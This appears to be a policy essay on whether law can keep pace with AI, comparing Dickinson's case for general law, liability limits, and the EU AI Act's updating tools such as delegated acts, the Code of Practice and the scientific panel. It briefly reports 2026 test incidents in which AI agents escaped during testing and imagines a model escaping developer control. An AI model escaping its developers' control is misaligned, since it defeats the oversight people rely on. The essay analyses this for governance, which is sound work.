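**Even a law that passed quickly can become outdated.** Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains this through the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Legislators have to work out a rule's content in advance, which makes it easy to follow but hard to change. A standard leaves the details to whoever applies it later. The AI Act's compute threshold, a rule, was out of date within about two years, but the duty to assess systemic risks, a standard, still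 makes sense. General wording doesn't always prevent problems, though. Congress tried to keep the US Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, but didn't foresee the disputes that home video recorders and later streaming would cause.

**Regulators lack knowledge.** Even a legislature that could pass laws quickly would need to know what to put in them. Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, as well as local roads, weather and how much risk people in each place will accept. The AI Office has a more basic version of this problem, since it learned of some of the 2026 test incidents from the press.

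Legislating sooner means acting on less evidence, but waiting for better evidence leaves people unprotected for longer. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen, whom Dickinson quotes, describe this as a choice between "reckless action" and "paralysis".

Evidence about slow regulators also doesn't transfer easily between countries. Much of it concerns US federal agencies, which face so many procedural requirements and lawsuits that they often issue informal guidance instead of formal rules. The European Commission wrote its guidelines on general-purpose models in less than three months. But those guidelines are also informal, and American critics complain that informal guidance escapes the public scrutiny a formal rule would get.

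### Dickinson's case for doing less

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should mostly leave new technology alone. His argument rests on four premises:

- General law is about wrongs such as fraud, carelessness and trespass, whatever tool someone uses to commit them.
- Courts decide after the event, with known facts and two opposing sides, whereas legislators have to guess.
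- Legislators who write special statutes depend on the advice of the companies they want to regulate, and the resulting laws tend to suit those companies.
- A special statute is hard to repeal once the technology has moved on.

He concludes that new laws should be "rare, modest, and general". He argues that companies should be free to innovate without permission and that the law should respond once someone has suffered harm.

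His first AI example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been to prison for bribery. Existing defamation law can cover such cases because it has never required a human to write the words. Liability depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and a careless design or a failure to correct a known error can be enough to show fault.

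Dickinson admits that a crash is harder to deal with when nobody can say why the software failed. Courts can still hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness and let the manufacturer try to disprove it. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a court let the claims go ahead in 2013, although the claimants' expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. Another legal scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, proposes treating an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines that do the same task.

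Dickinson also argues from history. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". After the Reformation spread through printed pamphlets, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an index of banned books, while the English Crown licensed printers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, and to avoid regulation, publishers adopted a strict code that limited American comics for decades.

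His engineering example is elevators. Courts at first mostly applied ordinary negligence law to them, but state legislatures then added very specific rules. Many states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute. New York barred women from the job before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

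The press and comics are weak comparisons because the authorities in those cases wanted to control what people read. A duty to test whether a model helps with nerve agents is closer to a safety rule for a machine. The elevator is a better comparison, but it supports Dickinson less than he suggests. He gives no accident figures from before and after the statutes, some of which also required safety clutches and automatic doors. He also cites a case in which general law failed. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. American courts took decades to abandon that rule, and until they did, victims often had no claim against the company best able to make the machine safe.

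Dickinson's evidence on the influence of large companies is stronger. California's legislature rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative funded by a property developer. Technology lobbyists helped soften the law, and large firms could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson accepts that the law still gave users more rights. More recently, the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi because of an age-verification law.

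Laws on frontier AI fit this pattern only in part. California's law suits large developers because it builds on safety frameworks they already had. But its heaviest duties don't apply to most small competitors, and in practice the same is true of the EU's rules. A law that large companies had designed to keep out small rivals would probably impose heavy duties on those rivals.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

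Dickinson's most detailed study is of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people used computers and legislators were thinking of criminals breaking into sensitive systems. The Act made it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In 1996 Congress extended the law to almost any computer connected to the internet, and companies could also sue under it.

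Then computers became part of everyday life, and employers set policies on how staff could use them. On a broad reading of the law, an employee who checked personal email at work "exceeded authorised access" and might have committed a federal crime. Prosecutors could choose whom to charge, and companies used the law in ordinary disputes with former employees.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons, which his department didn't allow. The court held, six to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to see the information even though he misused it.

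The case shows how badly a statute can age when a rare technology becomes common. But it may not support Dickinson's remedy of broad wording, because broad wording caused the trouble. Congress also made the problem worse by widening the law ten years after passing it, so neglect wasn't the only cause. A court did correct the law, as Dickinson says courts will, but only after 35 years, and AI developers will release many generations of models in that time.

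### Harms that damages cannot repair

Dickinson promises that the law will hold innovators accountable for "compensable harm". This approach works if the victim can prove who caused the damage, the responsible company can pay, and money can repair most of the damage. Defamation and car accidents usually meet these conditions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may meet them too, but the lawsuit against OpenAI relies on California's computer crime law, which is itself a technology-specific statute.

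A company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause, which legal scholars call "judgment-proof", has less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $500 million. For society, it would be worth spending almost $10 billion to remove the risk, but the owners gain nothing by spending more than $500 million.

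*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this problem affects large firms as well as individuals, and cites strong evidence of it in environmental law. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that charges according to risk makes the company pay in advance for harm it may cause later. But a company has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never have to pay, so a statute has to make the insurance compulsory. Dickinson suggests private insurance for people injured when nobody is at fault, which would compensate them but wouldn't make the developer more careful.

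*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a proposal by Weil (2024) for courts to award extra damages for smaller accidents that are linked to a much larger risk. If a model briefly escaped its developer's control and did minor damage, the court could also make the developer pay for the disaster it had risked. This keeps the decision with judges, as Dickinson prefers. It only works if disasters tend to follow smaller accidents that someone can sue over, and there may be no such accidents. A government could act as insurer of last resort for some losses, but if a disaster threatened human survival, it couldn't pay either.

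Liability for deliberate misuse is also hard to establish. If a customer used a model to make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that the developer had been careless, even though the customer did the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that liability law is reasonably well suited to many AI harms, but that its weaknesses appear "most acutely" in the governance of frontier development.

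Dickinson's best reply is that the harm caused by delaying approval is hard to see. People blame the US drug regulator when it approves a harmful medicine, but the patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to count, so its staff have more to fear from approving too much than too little. Officials who had to approve AI models would face the same pressure. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by letting developers decide whether to release a model.

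General law is therefore a reasonable default for most harms that AI products cause to particular people, but a poor one for the risks that the Code of Practice puts first, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The EU has also scaled back its plans to make claims for damages easier. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation, according to Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025).

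### Does the law really lag behind?

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that "keeping up" usefully describes what law should do. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complains that people who use the phrase rarely define it. Most new technology creates no need for new law, because existing law already covers what people do with it. The law of murder, for example, already covers killing someone with a newly invented device.

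When technology does cause legal problems, they tend to be of the same few kinds. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes four, and in a 2006 blog post on the same theory she described such problems with railways, genetic testing, computing and the internet. The table applies these four categories to general-purpose AI.

| Legal problem | Example from general-purpose AI | Who can fix it |
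|---|---|---|
| A new situation needs special rules | Before the AI Act, no EU law specifically required developers to test models for help with weapons | The legislature |
| It is unclear how existing rules apply | Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covered agents that escaped during tests | The courts, though the Commission can publish its own reading |
| Existing rules cover too much or too little | The compute threshold presumes that Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities, but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3 | The Commission, by delegated act |
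| A rule rests on facts that have changed | The Code's typical attackers are ten professionals with €1 million, but AI agents may make such attacks much cheaper | The Commission, by updating the Code |

Only the need for special rules clearly requires the legislature to act. People who complain that "the law" can't keep up are often describing a problem that a court or the Commission could correct. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law has relatively robust methods for adapting existing rules to new conditions.

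Bennett Moses and Dickinson agree that most new tools need no new law, but Bennett Moses does not share Dickinson's general presumption against special rules. Friedman (2001) argues in *Does Technology Require New Law?* that technology can change how hard it is to break or enforce a law even if the law's wording still fits perfectly, which weakens the comparison with murder. Making a biological weapon has long been a crime, but society has also relied on very few people knowing how to do it. If a model removes that obstacle, the prohibition is still clear but gives less protection.

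Other critics question whether early regulation does as much harm as its opponents claim. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) argues that Europe's technology companies trail America's mainly because of a fragmented digital market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract skilled migrants, rather than regulation. But she accepts that hasty or badly timed regulation can lock in an early design.

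Dickinson cites research that seems to contradict her. Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Both could be right, because a law can reduce the number of apps without explaining why Europe has so few large technology companies. The loss of apps is also weak evidence of how many developers would stop training frontier models because of the AI Act, since very few companies can afford to train one.

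### When delay is a choice

Some delays in regulating AI are government choices rather than inevitable results of the pacing problem. In June 2025, when the Code of Practice was late, Virkkunen told ministers in Luxembourg that she wouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines weren't ready, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2025). Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, called the industry's request for a pause reasonable but first wanted a plan for using the extra months. He said that postponing the rules for a year and doing nothing in the meantime would be futile.

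The EU then passed the Omnibus in just over eight months, about a fifth of the time the AI Act had taken. This shows that the full legislative procedure can move quickly when Parliament, the Council and the Commission all want the same result, but not that they could write new duties that fast. The Omnibus mostly postponed duties, so nobody had to agree on how to test a model or how much risk to accept.

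The compute threshold is better evidence of choice, because the Commission can change it without new legislation but has not. However, the Commission may be unsure whether to raise or lower the threshold rather than unwilling to change it, since each change would serve a different purpose.

### The Commission's defence of the Act

Virkkunen uses the speed of AI development as an argument for regulation. "These technologies are advancing so rapidly that safeguards are indispensable," she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August 2026 (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She pointed out that the Act requires providers to assess risks continuously, including after a model enters the market. If that duty works, it adapts to the technology, because a provider whose new model can attack computer networks has to assess that ability even if no legislator thought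 of it.

In October, when asked about the race between the United States and China, she went further and predicted that countries reluctant to regulate AI would "very quickly" come back to the idea, TVN24 reported. She said that without rules there was a risk of very serious incidents. In her view, the present danger was mainly to cybersecurity, but biological weapons and terrorists' access to advanced models could follow.

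The companies' best-known complaints are only partly about the Act being out of date. Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the Code, then still a draft, would impose "unworkable and technically unfeasible" requirements. The European executives who asked for a pause that July objected to unclear rules. A duty that adapts to each new model responds well to the charge that the law is obsolete, but it makes the complaint about clarity harder to answer, because companies can't know in advance exactly what it will require.

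In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group warned against compromising existing legislation. They wanted the EU to enforce the Act, but also said that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that regulation must evolve in step with the technology.

Virkkunen's defence works well for the duty to assess and reduce risks, but not for the compute threshold or the exemption for testing before release. Neither adjusts automatically, and both help decide whether the duty applies at all. A general duty also doesn't give the regulator the knowledge it lacks. Continuous assessment depends on the quality of the tests, and someone at the AI Office has to be able to judge that quality.

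Dickinson and Virkkunen disagree more about timing than about drafting. A duty to assess whatever risks a model poses is close to the kind of general standard Dickinson admires. But Virkkunen wants developers to meet that standard before anyone is hurt, while Dickinson would mostly wait to apply it until someone has been.

### Slowing the technology instead

Developers could slow down if institutions can't keep up. An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, discussed this idea. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve their own successors "across the industry", which could further widen the gap between AI and the law.

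Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on how fast AI advances, and worldwide cooperation between governments, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised only the evaluators, who would give outsiders more knowledge but wouldn't by themselves slow development. The steps that would slow it need agreement from competitors and governments.

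The argument for slowing down rests on the assumptions that companies control their own pace and that institutions would use the extra time well. Competition weakens the first assumption, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Standerski's warning about postponing the AI Act applies to the second. A year's pause in frontier training would achieve little if nobody used it to improve the tests or hire more evaluators.

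Within days, President Trump rejected the idea of new guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The best argument for his position is that a rival country might not slow down, so a pause could hand it the lead without making anyone safer. That is a better reason to make any slowdown international and verify that countries comply than to refuse safety rules that don't slow development much. Trump himself signed the voluntary accord on audits and internal controls at the end of September.

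Mark Zuckerberg objected on more practical grounds, suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back a release without an agreement, but not that every company would do so or would wait long enough when a competitor was about to release something better. Outsiders must also rely on Meta's account of how it weighed the risks.

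The Commission's advisers propose a middle course in their November statement. Lower-risk uses could advance quickly, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones would need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards first. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because it reserves the most caution for mistakes that people couldn't undo. The approach is easier to apply to products than to general-purpose models, whose uses the developer can't fully predict.

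### Where the positions part

Whether to wait for harm before regulating depends mainly on how bad the first serious harm could be. Dickinson's approach is attractive if the worst realistic accident resembles a plane crash, after which courts can award damages and engineers can learn what went wrong, but it is reckless if the first failure could kill millions. Useful evidence would include experiments on how much models help people with dangerous biological work, and the terms on which insurers offer cover, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. A few years without a disaster would prove little, since a rare disaster is unlikely in any short period, even when nobody is careful.

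There is also disagreement about who should decide what a general duty requires. Dickinson trusts judges to do this, while the EU relies first on the developer and then on the AI Office. The first enforcement cases under Article 55 will show whether officials can explain what the duty required of a company at the time. If they rely heavily on what they learned afterwards, the companies' complaint that the rules are unclear will look much stronger.

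The dispute is over whether procedure or politics delays legislation. The compute threshold is a fairly clean test, because changing it doesn't require the full legislative procedure. If it stays at 10^25 after the Commission has settled which purpose it should serve, slow procedure won't be a convincing excuse.

Bradford and Dickinson disagree about the costs of regulation and who bears them. Relevant evidence would include the number of companies, in Europe and elsewhere, that train models above the threshold, and any decision to withhold a model from the EU. But a single such decision would be weak evidence, because companies also delay releases for commercial reasons and may blame the law for those delays.

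The proposal to slow development will work only if competitors keep an agreement even when one of them would profit from breaking it. As of early December 2026, the leading developers have promised to admit evaluators but have not agreed on a common pace. The first real test of those promises will come when an embedded evaluator wants more time and a rival is about to release a better model.

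## Which legal designs keep a statute current, and at what cost?

Legislators who expect a technology to change can include ways to update a law in the law itself. The AI Act contains several, and academics have proposed others that go further. Most of them let someone other than the full legislature decide what companies must do. That can save time, but it can also make companies less sure of the rules and give voters less control over them.

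### Delegated acts

The EU AI Act relies mainly on delegated acts to keep its compute threshold current. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators for judging high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can't rewrite the definitions in Article 3. A delegated act could raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP or add a test score, but removing the word "specific" from the definition of systemic risk would require the full legislative procedure.

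The Commission writes a delegated act itself, and Parliament and the Council can block it but not amend it. Suppose the Commission adopts a new threshold on 15 January 2027 and notifies them the same day. If neither objects, the threshold changes in mid-April, or in mid-July if either extends the objection period.

Drafting and consultation add to that time, so a contested delegated act could take as long as the Omnibus, which went from proposal to law in just over eight months. The bigger advantage is that a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. They don't have to negotiate a joint text, and nobody can use the occasion to reopen other parts of the Act.

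Elected politicians keep more control over delegated acts than over guidelines or the Code. According to the European Commission's text of Article 97, the Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force stay valid.

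In the first two years of this power, the Commission didn't use it to change the threshold. Slow procedure can't be the reason, because the Commission never adopted an act for anyone to object to. Part of the reason is probably that it's still unsettled whether the threshold should rise or fall. Adding benchmarks would also require tests that the Commission could defend in court, and evaluators don't yet agree on their methods. Article 51(3) also makes it easier to put off the decision because it sets no deadline.

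Article 51(3) of the Act provides for updating the threshold, so Reuel and Undheim (2024) are wrong to say, in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, that the Act sets it "without provisions to update or revisit it". But their criticism describes the practice fairly well.

California does the reverse, requiring a state department to advise every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions but giving it no power to change them. A better design would combine the two by requiring the Commission to decide each year whether to change the threshold and to publish its reasons. Companies and governments would then lobby over the decision every year, but at least they would be arguing about published reasons.

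### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and others, according to ActuIA's *The European Commission Releases the Final Version of the Code of Good Practices* (2025). The Code can change without a vote in Parliament or the Council, and reviews are due every two years, the first by July 2027. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code and xAI, which had signed one chapter. The page mentioned no review.

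The way companies apply the Code can change before its text does. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply it consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the members discussed the safety and copyright chapters on 17 July. Signatories of the safety chapter also accept that "given the rapid pace of AI development" they should interpret the chapter by its purpose, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A company therefore can't easily defend a dangerous gap in its testing by pointing out that the Code never mentioned it, but it also has more difficulty knowing when it has done enough.

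Critics object that unelected people are shaping binding duties. Legally, the duties come from Articles 53 and 55, which Parliament and the Council adopted, and the Code only offers one way to meet them. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, also had to judge the Code adequate. But Article 55 is so general that whoever supplies the detail decides much of what companies do.

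The Code also affects companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signatories have some influence over updates because the Commission has to invite them to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. If AI agents made attacks cheap, the AI Office might want companies to defend their models against much stronger attackers. A company that found this too expensive could decline to sign and try to show that its existing security was good enough. If several large developers threatened to do this, the AI Office might weaken the update to keep them as signatories.

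Article 56 lets the Commission go further and give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply a law. The effect on a company that never signed is unclear. The measure would make the Code harder to ignore, but it would also strengthen the objection that its drafters are unelected.

### Guidelines and negotiated commitments

Guidelines are the quickest instrument because the Commission can publish them without anyone else's agreement. Its July 2025 guidelines are not legally binding, but in practice they settled two major questions: when a modified model counts as new and which developers must report to the AI Office. A company that disagrees can go to the Court of Justice, but few will want to sue their regulator over a definition.

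The Commission can revise its guidelines as quickly as it issued them. That helps when a developer finds a new training method, but a company may have planned a model around the old version. The Commission can limit the disruption by announcing changes in advance and applying the old version to models already in training.

Another quick method is to deal with companies individually. When the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before ordering measures. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct.

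A binding commitment from a single developer could be far more specific than Article 55. The developer might promise, for example, to cut its test environments off from the internet and let outsiders check them. The Commission could agree to this without first working out a rule for every developer. But the negotiations would be largely private, and a rival with the same weakness would have no matching obligation until the Commission dealt with it too. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no such commitments from a model developer.

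### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives outside experts a formal way to tell the AI Office that a model is dangerous or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who had supported revising the compute threshold.

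The panel can send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority must approve the alert, which has to set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures or designate it as a systemic-risk model.

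This could bring in an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 without changing the threshold. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. If at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse.

The European Commission mentions no qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's work up to 23 November 2026. An alert could exist without the public knowing, because the panel must protect confidential business information. Still, the panel seems to have worked mostly as an adviser, for example by contributing questions about the summer's escaped agents. According to the Commission, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control when they met on 23 November.

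Bertuzzi reported for MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it could use its full powers. Applications closed that September, but the Commission didn't appoint anyone until ten months into that one-year period, which undermined the plan. The Commission didn't need a new law to appoint the panel sooner.

Capture is less of a danger with the panel than with the Code, because members must have no conflict of interest with AI providers and they publish declarations of interests. Their independence from the AI Office is less clear. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel's published list, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission. His dual role may help the panel and the AI Office work together, but the panel is also supposed to warn the AI Office about risks the Office has missed.

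### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law by a fixed date. The table lists the main dates from the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which gives the text as it stood before the Omnibus.

| Date | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | High-risk areas, transparency duties and the system of supervision |
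| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked |

The European Commission is already carrying out the yearly review. A notice on the Portuguese government's digital portal, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), describes its report on the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The review doesn't cover the compute threshold, which has aged faster than either list.

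The first compulsory review of the whole Act, including the classification of models, comes four years after the duties for general-purpose models began. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then use more than 15,000 times as much compute as in 2023. The Commission may propose changes earlier, as it did with the Omnibus. A compulsory review matters most when the Commission would rather leave a subject alone, and this one comes very late for the compute threshold.

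Reviews create little legal uncertainty because the law stays the same until someone amends it. For the same reason, a review may produce only a report.

A sunset clause is more forceful, because the law, or part of it, lapses unless legislators renew it. The AI Act has no expiry date, and even the Commission's five-year power to adopt delegated acts renews by default. In the United States, the draft House bill applied an expiry date to a block on state AI laws. States would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing.

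Putting an expiry date on safety duties would be a risky way to keep them current. A company might delay spending on tests that could stop being compulsory in a year, and opponents could end the duties by preventing a vote. Putting an expiry date on the compute threshold alone would make more sense. But if the threshold of 10^25 FLOP lapsed and nothing replaced it, companies would have only the vague capability test to guide them. A safer version would keep the old figure until the Commission decided on a new one, and require the Commission to explain any delay publicly to Parliament.

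### Broad duties first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between standards and rules to the most capable AI systems, calling the standards "principles". A principle might be that such systems "should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to fine-tune every model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of the model's answers. Such a rule would become useless, or even harmful, once a better method appeared. Rules can also encourage box-ticking, where a company does exactly what the text requires and ignores an obvious danger.

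Schuett and colleagues treat how specific to make a rule as a matter of degree, to be decided separately for each requirement. Policymakers should ask how specific a requirement can be at the moment and who is best placed to fill in the detail. A five-day deadline for reporting incidents can be a precise rule now because applying it doesn't require better science, but a protocol for testing whether a model could escape human control probably can't be one yet.

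They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' own expertise. The law should probably then become more detailed over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
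- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these fit the record since 2024. Large developers coped with late guidance, although smaller firms had more trouble. The weak point is regulators' ability to judge compliance, since an official who knows too little to write a testing protocol may also know too little to evaluate a company's. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to build expertise for this reason. If governments adopt the broad duties without hiring experts, companies will largely supervise themselves.

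The EU partly follows this approach, with a broad duty in Article 55 and more detail in the Code. It is less clear how the EU would move to firmer rules. Developers invent most of the practices that later become standard, so they will have considerable influence over any rules based on those practices. A regulator can limit that influence by comparing several companies' methods and adopting the most careful one that works, even if it isn't the most common.

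### Adaptive governance

Reuel and Undheim want continuous updating to be the normal way to govern generative AI. They borrow the idea of adaptive governance from environmental policy, where officials who don't fully understand a fishery or forest try a measure, watch the results and revise it. Reuel and Undheim describe traditional AI governance as slow, static and limited to a few participants. They want governance that is fast and changeable, with companies, academics, civil society and citizens sharing the work.

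Reuel and Undheim's practical suggestions are easier to assess than the general idea. Governments would set up permanent committees that invite outside experts to review technical progress and recommend changes. The law would include a shorter procedure for adopting those recommendations, or set revision dates in advance. Governments could begin with a few pilot schemes. They also suggest requiring that about 3% of AI investment go to governance and safety, which would be about $6 billion a year based on the roughly $200 billion of worldwide investment they cite as a forecast for 2025.

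The EU already has parts of this approach in the scientific panel and the Code, which many kinds of participants helped draft. The drafting gives the approach mixed support, because more than 1,000 contributors produced a detailed text but finished it 69 days late. Reuel and Undheim concede that mass deliberation is often costly and ineffective.

They acknowledge four dangers: weak oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for business, and capture by industry. For the first three, they suggest remedies such as outside review boards, fixed consultation periods, published timetables, and transition periods in which both old and new rules are valid. These remedies are sensible, but most would slow the process down again. If every change required several layers of review and a transition period, updating the law might be little faster than using a delegated act.

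They offer no comparable remedy for capture, and move on to the speculative question of whether AI systems might one day influence their own regulation. Capture by companies is more urgent. A company with a large policy department can attend every revision meeting, unlike a small charity, and this advantage matters more the more often a government revises its rules.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020), who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, propose using private regulators. They argue that companies spend far more on developing AI than governments spend on working out how to regulate it, and that public bodies attract few people with technical expertise. They expect a market for regulation to draw money and engineers to the problem.

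The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators, each with its own way of meeting the target. Every car company would have to buy one regulator's services. The regulator might collect data from the cars, use software to detect dangerous driving, and fine the company if necessary. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but all the regulators would have to meet the government's target. The government would test their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

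The law would state only the required result, so a private regulator could change its methods overnight. The government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Unlike self-regulation, this design wouldn't let companies choose the required result or go without a regulator.

The arrangement suits cars much better than the most capable AI models. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to compare regulators' results. Disasters involving biological weapons are so rare that a regulator that was careless about them might have a perfect record for years before one happened.

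Private regulators would also have too few customers. Clark and Hadfield warn that competition among them will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. The Commission sent its August 2026 safety questions to about ten companies. If five private regulators shared those companies equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. That would make it hard for a regulator to tell a client that its new model wasn't ready.

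Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures of mixed public and private oversight. They see more promise in private certification of medical devices and in the UK's approved regulators of legal services. Their main remedy for lenient regulators is a government willing to revoke their licences, which again depends on officials who can recognise poor work.

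Illinois's audit law partly resembles a regulatory market, since it requires developers to use private auditors. But those auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and the state's rules. In a regulatory market, private firms would write the detailed requirements and answer to the government for the results. Relying on private firms is therefore less risky in Illinois, but also less useful, because auditors there can't tighten a weak framework.

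### Slow rules or too few experts?

All these designs need people who understand the models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The figures may not count exactly the same jobs, but that would not explain so large a gap.

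The unit's staff numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that it can't cope. If the AI Office received about 50 Model Reports a year, 36 people working 220 days each could spend about 158 person-days per report. But they also have to test models, question companies and respond to incidents, so they would have less time than that for the reports. The Omnibus added to the AI Office's work by making it supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large platforms.

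People with the right skills may be harder to find than posts for them. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The scientific panel helps, and its members can take part in evaluations, but they also have other jobs.

Hiring more experts wouldn't let the Commission remove the exemption for testing before release, or make a protein model general-purpose if a court decided that it wasn't. Parliament and the Council would have to change the text. For questions about which models and activities the Act covers, slow legislation is a tighter limit than the number of experts.

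For models the Act clearly covers, the shortage of experts looks more serious than slow procedure. The Commission can already demand evidence, order an evaluation, update the Code with the signatories' agreement and accept binding commitments, but it needs people who can tell a thorough test from a poor one before the next model arrives. A faster procedure would do little good if the AI Office's staff didn't know what a new rule should require.

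The Commission doesn't have to report on whether the AI Office has enough resources until August 2028, two years after enforcement began. But it can hire more evaluators before then without amending the Act, if Parliament and the Council approve the money in the EU's annual budget.
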